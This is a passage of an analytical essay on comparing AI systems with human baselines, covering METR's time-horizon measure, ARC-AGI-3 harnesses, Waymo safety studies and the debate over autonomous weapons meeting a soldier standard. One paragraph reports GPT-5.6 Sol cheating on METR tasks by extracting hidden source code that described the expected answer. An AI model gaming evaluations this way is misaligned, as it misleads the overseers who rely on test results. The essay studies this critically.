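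The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon also does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR reports that when GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

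This measure is appealing because most readers have some idea of what an engineer can do in five hours, even if they have never heard of the benchmark. It also covers a very wide range. In January 2026, METR put the first version of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. It would have been hard to measure both with an ordinary exam, because either GPT-4 would have failed nearly every question or Claude Opus 4.5 would have passed nearly all of them. The common scale also let METR estimate that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and faster in the later part of that period.

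### Running out of human times

The scale is weakest for the longest tasks, because timing people on them is slow and expensive. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. Of the 228, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. The horizons of the newest models depend most on long tasks, so METR compares these models least with real people.

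In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) treats METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 with caution, although she works there. The model's time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, or from less than a working day to well over a working week. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using.

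Changing the tasks also changes the results. When METR adopted the larger set, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one GPT-4 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, though neither model's ability had changed. METR concluded that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, suggests that the trend is more robust than the individual values. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR's calculation treats as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But accounting for people's failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of a task that some professionals fail. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave its harder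 tasks to more skilled people, a potentially serious bias that would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and could also distort the doubling time.

Human time is also an uneven measure of how difficult tasks are for machines. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks hardly got more difficult for the systems as human time rose from about 2 to 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Human time is a good measure of how much work a task takes a person, but a different part of the task may be hard for a machine.

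Then there is the question of what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
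|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The standard rule seems right for measuring what the model would deliver, because a client would not pay a contractor who had copied the answer. But it may underestimate what the model can do, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

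Most jobs are also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear goals that a computer can check. The professionals it tests start with no background on a project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers rather than to people who already know the project. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for research work inside the company. By October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They did far better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing code to run finished models (25%).

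In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do on real work. The gap is large and in the direction METR's own caveats suggest. But OpenAI's tasks, models and time estimates differ from METR's, so comparing the two sets of figures can't show how much of the gap comes from messiness. OpenAI's success rates, which were 23% and 13% in March, had also roughly doubled or better by October.

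METR has since tried to measure more of this kind of work. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warning in the title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. The time horizon continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

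### ARC-AGI-3 and the test harness

METR's difficulties come mostly from timing experts on long tasks. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this by using short games that members of the public can play. The games have no instructions, so players must discover the controls, rules and goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the human reference as 100%, meaning that people can solve every game. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one test and 99.9% in another.

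The main difference between the tests was the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries information from one move to the next. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so the model can reuse earlier work. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when the testers set its reasoning effort to "none", but never scored above 62.7% with the Standard harness at any setting.

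OpenAI had found something similar two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model solved all six levels of one game in a harness with both features. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

Human players remembered what they had just tried without having to decide which thoughts to save, so in that respect the adapter is closer to the conditions under which people took the test. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and because it believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to cope with those conditions. Either choice is defensible, but comparing a score from one setup with a score from the other is not. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a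 harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% with the adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without it. TNW had published that comparison too.

Test conditions can also favor the model. ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness that let it write and run its own code, and the model built maze solvers and other tools for particular games. The people in the study had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

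The human baseline of 100% reflects what some member of a group can do on each game. According to VISTA, 486 members of the public took part, and each game was tried by ten people who had never seen it before and had at most 30 minutes to finish. The organisers kept a game if at least two of the ten independently completed every level. A game that eight of the ten failed to finish could therefore stay in the benchmark and count as solvable by humans. It is possible that no single participant could have solved every game.

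ARC-AGI-3 also scores efficiency by counting the actions a player takes. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets the baseline for each level at the upper median of people's first attempts, so if four people finish in 40, 55, 70 and 120 actions, the baseline is 70. The calculation leaves out people who did not complete the level, so the "median human" is someone who succeeded. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That is a strong result against a fairly demanding baseline. ARC Prize nevertheless says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals that most real situations lack.

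### Which driver?

Driving offers a much larger human baseline than any of these studies, drawn from ordinary life. Police and insurers record crashes, and transport departments estimate how far people drive, so researchers can calculate how often drivers injure someone per million miles. There is no such record for soldiers. Comparisons with driverless cars still need care, because people do not report every crash to the police, while American regulators require companies with driverless cars to report many minor ones.

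Kusano and colleagues, several of whom work for the robotaxi company Waymo, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in a 2025 paper in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The paper covers 56.7 million miles that the cars drove with nobody at the wheel, up to January of that year. The researchers adjusted the human figures to match the places and types of road where the cars operated. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian, and 96% fewer crashes between vehicles at junctions in which someone was hurt.

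These are large differences, and the study was peer reviewed, though the company's own staff did much of the work. The study covered too few miles to establish much about deaths. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so one would expect fewer than one death over the distance Waymo covered, even with average human drivers. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than the human one.

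Waymo's study uses the average driver as its benchmark, or more exactly the average mile. That average includes miles driven by drunk, exhausted and distracted people, who cause far more than their share of crashes. Imagine 100 people who drive equal distances. Ninety have one injury crash per million miles and ten reckless drivers have eleven each, so the average is two. A machine with a rate of 1.5 would be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than ninety of the 100. Replacing all 100 with the machine would prevent crashes, but a careful driver who switched to it would be more likely to crash.

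Waymo's researchers therefore also built a stricter comparator called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"). It is a computer model of a driver who is sober, never looks away and reacts as quickly as attentive people do in real traffic. No person drives like this all the time. In 2022, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what would have happened if NIEON or Waymo's software had been driving the car that had to respond to the danger. In the simulations, NIEON prevented 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's software prevented 75%.

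The software's lead over NIEON is much narrower than its lead over the average driver, and it was measured in simulations that the company designed. The comparison is still useful because it alone isolates how much of the software's benefit comes from reacting better than a sober, attentive driver. Crash statistics combine that with the benefit of never being drunk or looking at a phone.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making British roads safer overall. The phrase resembles the test for careless driving, in which a court asks whether someone drove worse than a competent and careful driver would have. Nobody has measured the crash rate of such drivers, and a court doesn't need it, because it judges what the defendant did on a particular occasion.

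A low crash rate does not show whether a particular manoeuvre was acceptable. In December 2025, Waymo announced a recall of its software after its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, which a careful and competent driver does not do. Conversely, a driver can handle an emergency as the law expects and still hit someone. A regulator who wants fewer injuries nationwide can reasonably compare a system with the average driver, but a court deciding whether one manoeuvre was acceptable needs to compare it with the careful and competent driver.

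### What a test leaves out for people

Britain's practical driving test lasts about forty minutes, and the examiner does not stage dangers such as a child running into the road. The test works because the examiner can assume a lot about human candidates. Those who check their mirrors and park neatly have also lived for at least seventeen years, and they know that a child may follow a ball that rolls out between parked cars. The examiner could not assume any of this about software that drove the same route perfectly.

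A test is valid if its score supports the conclusions people draw from it. Exams for humans rely on abilities that tend to occur together in people. Someone who writes a good exam answer on contract law can usually also tell when a client has left something out of the story, so examiners don't have to check for that. A machine that gives the same answer may lack the second ability. The same score can therefore support broader conclusions about a person than about a machine.

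METR asked models to design tests of AI and had its researchers score them. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. By contrast, a human engineer who could handle software projects lasting a day or two would probably have a useful opinion about which tests are worth running. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had already found that agents performed worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole work instead of running automatic checks on it.

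Skill at long coding tasks is therefore a poorer guide to general judgement in these models than it would be in a person. The coding results are still sound evidence about well-defined software work, but testers have to test other abilities directly. For a weapon, these include the ability to recognise a surrender.

### After machines pass the human mark

A human baseline becomes less informative once most new machines exceed it. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter leave little room to distinguish it from a better model. The testers can switch to a harder reference. ARC-AGI-3 records the best first attempt by any participant on each level and estimates the fewest actions that a player who already understood the game would need. Chess programmers now rate their engines by playing them against one another instead of comparing them with people.

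METR's scale has no upper limit in principle, but someone has to supply the human times. Timing three engineers on a three-month project would take nine months of skilled work and produce one data point. For research tasks, there may also be no agreed way to tell whether the engineers succeeded. K-Bench, which scores AI agents on real requests from scientists, has no expert baseline and acknowledges that the gap between the models it tests and human performance is therefore unknown. It can still rank the models against each other.

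Matching or exceeding human performance does not make a machine's remaining errors acceptable. If driverless cars cause 85% fewer serious crashes than people do, replacing human drivers with them would spare many people from harm. But an engineer cannot tell from that figure whether the remaining crashes were avoidable. The standard may also reasonably rise once a better machine exists, just as nobody would approve a new car today because it was safer than one from 1970.

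Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position*, recommend "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together, partly because these can measure whether the system is helpful and whether its user can understand it. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, similarly criticise a focus on superhuman performance by machines acting alone. A team test also needs a baseline, and the natural one is the same person working without the machine. For a military decision-support system, that would mean comparing officers who have the software with equally trained officers who don't, and giving both groups the same intelligence and deadline.

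## Requiring a weapon to do at least as well as a soldier

No army publishes anything like the crash statistics that let Waymo compare its cars with human drivers. Supporters of autonomous weapons make a similar comparison anyway. They argue that soldiers attack the wrong people so often that a machine could do better, and that armies should be free to use any machine that does.

### Arkin's case and Heller's rule

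The American roboticist Ronald Arkin was an early supporter. In 2013, he called soldiers' record of obeying IHL "dismal" and argued that advanced autonomous weapons could save enough civilians to make their use "a moral requirement". Trabucco and Heller list his six reasons in *Beyond the Ban*. The most distinctive is that a machine has no instinct for self-preservation. A soldier who waits to see what a stranger is carrying may be killed, but an army can accept the loss of a machine, so its designers can make it hold fire until it has more information.

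Arkin also expected machines to have better sensors than human eyes, and to combine information faster and from more sources. They would not feel fear, hatred or exhaustion, or discard new information because it didn't fit their expectations, an error known as scenario fulfilment. His last reason was that a robot working beside soldiers could report any war crimes it recorded.

Arkin's reasons do not settle how good a weapon must be before an army may use it. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller set out a more exact standard in his 2023 article *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. A state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if the weapon can comply with IHL at least as well as human soldiers, and the state must prove that the weapon meets this standard. In the same article, Heller predicted that machines would eventually obey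 IHL better than soldiers ever have. He restated the standard in 2025, when he answered his critics in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*.

The rule applies to one situation at a time, so a weapon could meet the standard on the open sea and fail in a town. Heller thinks machines may outperform soldiers in the air and at sea fairly soon. He writes that outperforming them in close fighting in dense cities may take decades and may never happen. He says he would join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if machines turned out to be unable to do better than people.

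Trabucco and Heller argue that the duty to take feasible precautions would legally oblige a state to use a weapon that spares more civilians than its soldiers do, which would make Arkin's moral requirement a legal one.

The rule is relative, so a weapon does not have to reach a fixed level of accuracy. That makes sense if the alternative is a worse attack by people, but it sets a low bar for an army with careless soldiers. Heller refers to "human soldiers" but doesn't specify which ones. As with driverless cars, a regulator could choose the average or a stricter standard, such as a rested and well-trained soldier who follows the rules of engagement. The comparison also depends on the soldiers' weapons. A drone might easily spare more civilians than an artillery crew firing from 20 kilometres away but fewer than a patrol that can walk up to a building and check who is inside.

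### The idealised soldier

Heller's main complaint is that critics compare machines with a soldier who doesn't exist, one who sees the world accurately, reasons well, keeps anger and fear out of the decision, and does what he intended to do.

Heller's main example adapts a case from Human Rights Watch, in which two children play with toy guns near a soldier while their frightened mother looks on. Human Rights Watch argued that a soldier could identify with the mother's fear and recognise that the children were playing, whereas a machine could not. Heller concedes that a person is better able to understand this scene if the guns look real, but he points out that people who can judge correctly often fail to.

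He then makes the soldier a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and recently saw a close friend die. There is fighting all around him, and the boys are now fifteen. To spare them, the soldier has to get every step right: read the mother's face, see that the boys are playing, conclude that they aren't taking part in hostilities, and lower his weapon before he fires in self-defence.

In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), the political theorist Elke Schwarz and the ethicist Neil Renic deny that critics hold such a flattering view of people, and write that they know of no criticism of autonomous weapons that depends on people in war being mostly good. Some objections would apply even to a machine that outperformed every soldier. But the argument about the children depends on a soldier recognising fear, and Heller cites research in which people often mistook fear for sadness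 and sadness for anger. He is right that claims about who will make fewer mistakes should compare the machine with real soldiers.

### What the shooting experiments measured

That makes the evidence on real people important, and Heller draws much of it from laboratory psychology. He describes experiments in which Joshua Correll and colleagues briefly showed police officers pictures of Black and white men holding either guns or objects like phones and wallets. According to Heller, the officers mistakenly shot Black suspects "far more often" than white ones.

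In *The Police Officer’s Dilemma*, Correll, Park and colleagues used a simple video game to test people who, despite the paper's title, were not police officers. The participants in the first study were white. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, a later paper on the same task, describes the people in this research as undergraduates and community samples.

In the game, a man appears against a street scene with an object in his hand. The player presses one button to shoot if it is a gun and another to hold fire if it is not. In the first study by Correll and colleagues, players were quicker to shoot armed men if the men were Black, and quicker to hold fire on unarmed men if the men were white. In the second study, players had less time, and the bias appeared as errors. The later paper gives 630 and 850 milliseconds as typical deadlines. With the shorter deadline,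 players are more likely to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed white men, while with the longer one the bias shows up mostly in how fast they respond.

An extra fifth of a second can therefore turn a wrong decision to shoot into a correct but slower one. This supports Heller's point that time pressure is dangerous, but it also means the error rate in the game is a poor estimate of the error rate for soldiers in general. A sentry surprised in a doorway may have less than a second to decide, while a sniper or drone crew may watch someone for an hour.

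Heller also reports that the target's race did not affect how well players distinguished guns from harmless objects, but players needed less certainty before they shot a Black man. A person can therefore see accurately and still shoot too readily, so an army that wants fewer mistakes can work on how certain soldiers must be before they shoot, as well as on eyesight and equipment.

Later experiments did include police. In *The World Is Not Black and White*, Sadler, Correll and colleagues found anti-Black bias in the response times of both officers and college-aged participants. Other work with police suggests that training may not remove the delay when a target contradicts a stereotype, but does affect whether the person shoots. Heller concludes from different research that it is almost impossible to remove biases from soldiers' judgement in combat. The police findings suggest that training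 can help more than he allows, but they also come from experiments in which participants pressed a button in response to images on a screen.

The bias is modest in the one study here that gives comparable figures. *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* reports on roughly 440 police officers and civilians who played the game with Arab and white targets. They made fewer errors with armed Arab men than with armed white men (effect size *dz* = 0.23) and responded faster to them (*dz* = 0.34). The effect size is the average difference divided by the spread of that difference among participants. If the differences follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.23 means that about 59% of people would make fewer errors with the armed Arab men. That result does not by itself show that participants shot more unarmed Arabs.

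Heller's most directly military example is an experiment by Kevin Fleming and colleagues with American cadets. The cadets saw a man's face or figure, then a gun or a tool, and had to decide quickly whether to shoot. Heller reports that they mistook tools for guns more often after seeing Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. *Understanding racial bias through electroencephalography*, a review that also describes the experiment, adds that the cadets were faster and more accurate when the object shown after these men was a gun. Neither account gives the number of cadets or of additional mistakes, so the study shows that the cadets were biased towards seeing a gun but can't be used to estimate an error rate.

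Holding a weapon may affect what a soldier sees. Heller cites experiments in which students holding a gun were more likely than students holding a ball to identify objects in other people's hands as guns. A later randomised trial, *Wielding a gun increases judgments of others as holding guns*, reports the same effect. An unarmed machine sensor would not have this particular problem.

An exercise with live role players comes closer to combat. In *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, 24 participants who had not yet received any training each faced three people, using non-lethal training ammunition. All 24 shot the armed attacker. Six also shot an aggressive but unarmed person, and two shot a passive, unarmed person. One participant shot both, so seven of the 24 (29%) shot at least one unarmed person. With so few participants, the 95% confidence interval for that share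 runs from about 15% to 49%.

These experiments are good evidence that expectations and time pressure influence whom people shoot, but much weaker evidence of how many civilians soldiers shoot. The player of a video game is in no danger and cannot take cover, shout a warning or ask a comrade for a second opinion. Real soldiers are more frightened, which probably makes their decisions worse, but they often have these options and more time, which probably makes their decisions better. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

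### Soldiers who are tired, frightened or angry

Heller's other studies get closer to military work, because they test trained people at military or police tasks and often under strain.

| People tested | Task | Result, as Heller reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 US soldiers | A shooting test that approximated combat | A quarter fell below the lowest qualifying standard, 23 hits out of 40 |
| Norwegian military cadets with extreme sleep loss | An order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants | 59% were willing to obey |
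| Experienced infantry in a state of high anxiety | Shooting at targets | Accuracy fell by 20% to 40% |
| Police officers in a state of high anxiety | Shooting armed suspects but not surrendering ones | Wrong decisions almost doubled, to nearly 20% |
| Naval air-defence officers | Judging the threat from aircraft in a simulation | Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees |

The studies measure different abilities. The first and third concern aim. Better aim makes a soldier less likely to hit a bystander by accident, but more likely to kill someone targeted by mistake. The cadets' result concerns obedience, and a machine that carries out every order would do worse than the 41% who were unwilling. Only the police and the air-defence officers had to identify threats. Their results are worrying, and the second finding suggests that experience may not help much.

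In 2006, the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq about battlefield ethics. Arkin has used the results to argue for ethical robots. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About one in ten reported hitting or kicking non-combatants or damaging their property when it was not necessary. Heller cites a related finding that angry American soldiers were more likely than others to do such things.

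This survey is better than a laboratory test in one respect, because the respondents were at war. Their answers were anonymous, but some probably still concealed what they had done, so the true figure may be higher than one in ten. However, the survey did not measure how often anyone mistook a civilian for a combatant. Its results would matter a great deal for a robot that replaced infantry at a checkpoint, but less for a loitering munition, which never searches a house or handles a prisoner and would usually be used in place of a drone pilot far from the people on the ground.

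### The missing statistics

The most damaging objection to the comparison is that it lacks a human baseline from war. In *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, the international lawyer Marta Bo (2025) asks how anyone can compare machine errors with human targeting errors without statistics on the human errors.

Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused 50% of those in Afghanistan. Trabucco and Heller add that American forces themselves destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and fighting vehicles lost in the 1991 Gulf War.

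All these figures are shares of the harm done. Comparing soldiers with a machine requires an error rate, which also depends on how many times soldiers could have made the mistake. For example, two armies might each kill 100 civilians, half of them because soldiers mistook them for combatants. If the first army's soldiers had to judge 100,000 civilians and the second's only 1,000, the first would have fatally misjudged one civilian in 2,000 and the second one in 20.

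The missing number is hard to collect because soldiers rarely report the people they looked at and decided not to shoot. Armies also keep much of their targeting data secret. Drone video might make it possible to count some of these decisions, but someone would still have to identify each person.

Heller accepts that this is a legitimate concern. He replies that psychologists have learned a lot about how likely soldiers are to make mistakes, even though they cannot reproduce combat with complete realism, and that Bo gives no reason to doubt those studies. He also points to extensive statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot. This evidence shows that soldiers are fallible, which Bo does not dispute, but it doesn't establish the error rate that Heller's rule requires. The studies measure how performance changes with fear or fatigue in particular exercises, and marksmanship scores don't measure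 whether the soldier chose the right target.

Heller requires the state to prove that its weapon does at least as well as soldiers, and the state has not met that burden if nobody knows how well soldiers do. The missing statistics therefore mean that few weapons could satisfy his rule today in places with many civilians, though they do not refute the rule itself. If applied strictly, the rule could block most uses of autonomous weapons in towns for years, a result many of Heller's critics would welcome.

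Bo also objects that states have not agreed how many errors are acceptable. She asks whether a weapon that was wrong 50% of the time, or 70%, would be inherently indiscriminate and so unlawful anywhere. Heller's relative standard avoids the need for a number in most decisions, but not in all of them, since two equally poor methods of attack could both be too inaccurate to use lawfully. Bo notes that in medicine, people tolerate fewer errors from AI than from other people, so the public might reject a weapon that had met Heller's standard.

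### A plan for collecting the evidence

Trabucco and Heller had already called for better data in 2022. They propose six steps for each rule of IHL. Researchers would first list the mental tasks that compliance requires. They would then measure how well machines and soldiers do those tasks now and forecast how each will improve. Finally, they would map the situations in which each would do better.

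One of their examples is a real attack in Afghanistan. A group of women and girls were cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where the enemy had previously attacked American troops. To avoid shooting them, a soldier or machine would have to recognise that their clothes were civilian, that they wore no military sign, that they were cutting grass instead of digging a fighting position, and that the sickles were not rifles. American soldiers mistook the sickles for guns and inferred hostile intent from the earlier attacks. They also assumed the farmers were men because none wore a headscarf, but the women were using their headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one and injured four others.

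The list of tasks makes the comparison much more useful. A machine would not come to expect ambushes from having survived one, and a good camera might show the sickles clearly. But if its designers had trained it on pictures of women in headscarves, the missing headscarves might mislead it as they misled the soldiers. Researchers could test soldiers and software on this scene, and would learn more from the result than from a general accuracy figure for either.

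The forecasts are the weaker part of the plan. They can help a government decide which research to fund, as Trabucco and Heller suggest, but they can't justify using a weapon now, because people under attack are exposed to the current weapon rather than the one forecast.

### The idealised machine

Schwarz and Renic turn Heller's charge around and accuse him of comparing flawed soldiers with an imagined perfect machine. They trace two of his accuracy figures to the companies that sell the products. One is Malong Technologies' claim of 94.78% accuracy in object recognition. The other, that a system called PatScan detects weapons with "nearly 95%" certainty, comes from a promotional video for a product designed to find concealed weapons in places such as shopping centres and hotels.

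Even if the 95% figure were true, most of the people a detector flags could be unarmed. Suppose it is right about 95% of armed people and 95% of unarmed people, and that ten people in a crowd of 1,000 are armed. It would flag nine or ten of them, along with about 50 of the 990 who are unarmed, so roughly five out of six people it flagged would have no weapon. Heller warns that soldiers neglect base rates, such as the share of people who are armed in this example. Anyone who reads "95% accurate" as "95% of alarms are genuine" makes the same mistake.

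Schwarz and Renic also doubt that test results carry over to war. Developers often train systems on limited or synthetic data, and small differences between the training data and the battlefield can change what a system does. Noise and heat don't distress a machine, but rain, smoke and camouflage degrade its images. Computer vision has particular trouble with human actions, because people perform the same action in different ways and different actions can look alike. This weakens Trabucco and Heller's claim that recognising surrender is simple because a machine only has to recognise a white flag or raised hands. A still picture of raised arms could show someone surrendering or about to throw a grenade.

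Bo adds that human bias can enter a machine through the examples and labels people give it. Facial recognition software, for instance, has been more accurate for men than for women and for lighter skin than for darker. If the soldiers who label the training pictures are too ready to see guns in the hands of men in robes, the software may learn to make the same mistake.

Heller replies that all these problems affect soldiers too. No training can prepare them for everything they will meet in war, and success in an exercise does not guarantee success in battle. Machines can practise more situations because they do not need to eat, sleep or go home. They also do not need to train for the fear of death, which no exercise can safely recreate. Engineers have removed biases from AI systems in several civilian uses, whereas decades of effort have done little to remove them from people.

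This is a reasonable argument for expecting machines to improve faster than soldiers. It is less convincing as a claim about testing because, as with the driving test, success in a few exercises supports broader conclusions about a person than about software. More practice helps a machine only if the exercises resemble the war in which it will be used.

Heller concedes that machines may not yet be better than people even at recognising objects, and that companies' claims deserve suspicion. He calls his optimism a prediction that could be wrong. On present evidence, the prediction is plausible for simple settings but unproven for crowded ones.

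### Fewer errors but more civilians shot

Even with good statistics for both soldiers and machines, the comparison would depend on which errors the testers counted. In an invented example, a soldier and a machine each judge the same 1,000 people, of whom 900 are civilians and 100 are combatants. The soldier wrongly shoots 36 civilians and fails to shoot 20 combatants. The machine wrongly shoots 45 civilians and fails to shoot 5 combatants. The machine makes fewer errors in total, 50 compared with 56, but it shoots more civilians.

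| | Soldier | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians shot, out of 900 | 36 | 45 |
| Combatants missed, out of 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Total errors | 56 | 50 |
| Overall accuracy | 94.4% | 95.0% |

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the machine as more accurate than a soldier, even though it shoots nine more civilians. Its higher accuracy comes entirely from missing fewer combatants.

Heller's rule concerns compliance with IHL, which does not treat the two kinds of error equally. The principle of distinction forbids attacks on civilians, but no rule obliges a soldier to shoot every enemy. The machine should therefore fail if compliance is measured by civilian casualties. A commander might object that the 15 additional combatants it shoots could otherwise have killed people, perhaps including civilians. That is a real military benefit, but IHL does not let an army shoot civilians in exchange for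 it.

Error rates also differ from rates of lawbreaking. A soldier who shoots a civilian after taking every feasible precaution has made a terrible mistake but may not have broken the law, and one who fires carelessly may have broken it even if he happens to hit a combatant. Heller notes that an honest mistake about a target is generally not a war crime. Counting wrongly shot civilians is still a sensible way to compare soldiers with machines, because it measures the harm that the rules are meant to prevent. To show compliance with the law, a state would also have to review how its soldiers and weapons reached their decisions.

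The overall score also depends on the proportion of civilians in the area. If this proportion is *c*, the soldier's overall error rate is 0.04*c* + 0.20(1 − *c*), while the machine's is always 0.05. The machine makes fewer errors overall if less than 93.75% of the people are civilians, and more above that. On a battlefield with 500 civilians and 500 combatants, it would make 50 errors against the soldier's 120, but it would shoot 25 civilians against the soldier's 20. A test designer could therefore make the machine win on overall score by adding combatants to the test.

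Engineers could adjust the machine, however. Most recognition software gives each target a score, and its operators choose how high the score must be before the weapon fires. If they raised that threshold, the machine might shoot only 3% of the civilians but miss 12% of the combatants. It would then shoot 27 civilians and miss 12 combatants, which is better than the soldier on both counts. This illustrates Arkin's first reason, that an army can tell a machine to wait for more certainty without asking anyone to risk their life. But a commander who was losing a battle could also lower the threshold, and the weapon would then be operating at a setting that the test had not covered.

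### More weapons, more encounters

A machine could be safer than a soldier in every encounter and still harm more civilians over a war. Suppose engineers improve the example machine until it wrongly shoots 2% of the civilians it meets, half the soldier's rate. If it replaces the soldier and meets the same 900 civilians, it shoots 18 instead of 36. But if the weapons are cheap and no crew is at risk, commanders may send them to places where they would not have sent a patrol. With three times as many encounters, the machines would meet 2,700 civilians and wrongly shoot 54.

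The expected number of civilians shot is the number of encounters multiplied by the error rate. Halving the error rate reduces the total only if the number of encounters less than doubles. A weapon with a tenth of a soldier's error rate would be expected to shoot more civilians than the soldier if it were used more than ten times as often.

The additional attacks may replace something worse. If the machines made it unnecessary to shell a town, and the shelling would have killed 30 civilians, the fair comparison would be 54 deaths with the machines against 66 without them. Weapons that ended a war sooner could save many more people. Accounting for these effects requires comparing whole campaigns, which makes the forecasts much less certain.

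Heller's rule does not account for this effect because it judges each combat situation separately. A weapon could pass in every situation while the number of situations grew. Heller does address a related problem, that replacing soldiers with machines reduces the casualties democratic states suffer in war and so makes it easier for them to start one. He considers this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons. He answers that most weapons of the past century had the same effect, so the objection is really to modern warfare. That may be true, but someone who wants fewer civilian deaths would still have a reason to limit how many such weapons an army uses.

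### Meaningful human certification

Heller wants people to judge the weapon before the battle rather than control each attack during it. He adopts the phrase "meaningful human certification" from the engineer M. L. Cummings. To certify a weapon, people first choose a lawful target, group of targets or class of targets, and then make sure that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as human soldiers could.

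Heller prefers this to supervision because of when people make the decisions. Psychologists distinguish quick, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate reasoning, and Heller argues that combat forces people to rely on the first, which is more prone to error. A person who supervises a weapon in combat faces much the same pressure as a soldier. Programmers and the people who activate weapons have more time, are usually better rested, and can consult others, so their decisions should be better.

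Heller says more about when certification should happen than about what a certificate would have to contain. The problems with the comparison suggest that a certificate would need to specify the type of target and the conditions of use, since a weapon that can tell a tank from a lorry in a desert may not be able to do it in a snowy village. It would also need a human baseline from soldiers given a realistic alternative weapon and the same information and time. Finally, it would have to report wrongly attacked civilians separately from missed combatants, and fix the threshold at which the weapon fires.

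The tests would have to be large. Suppose soldiers are known to wrongly shoot 4% of civilians in some situation, and the weapon's true rate is 3%. To have an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that the weapon is better, testers would need about 2,200 encounters with civilians. If they also had to measure the soldiers' rate, they would need about 4,200 encounters for the soldiers and another 4,200 for the weapon. They would need even more if the weapon's errors tended to occur together, and they would have to repeat the work for each kind of situation. Simulations could supply many encounters cheaply, but the result would depend on how closely the simulation resembled the battlefield.

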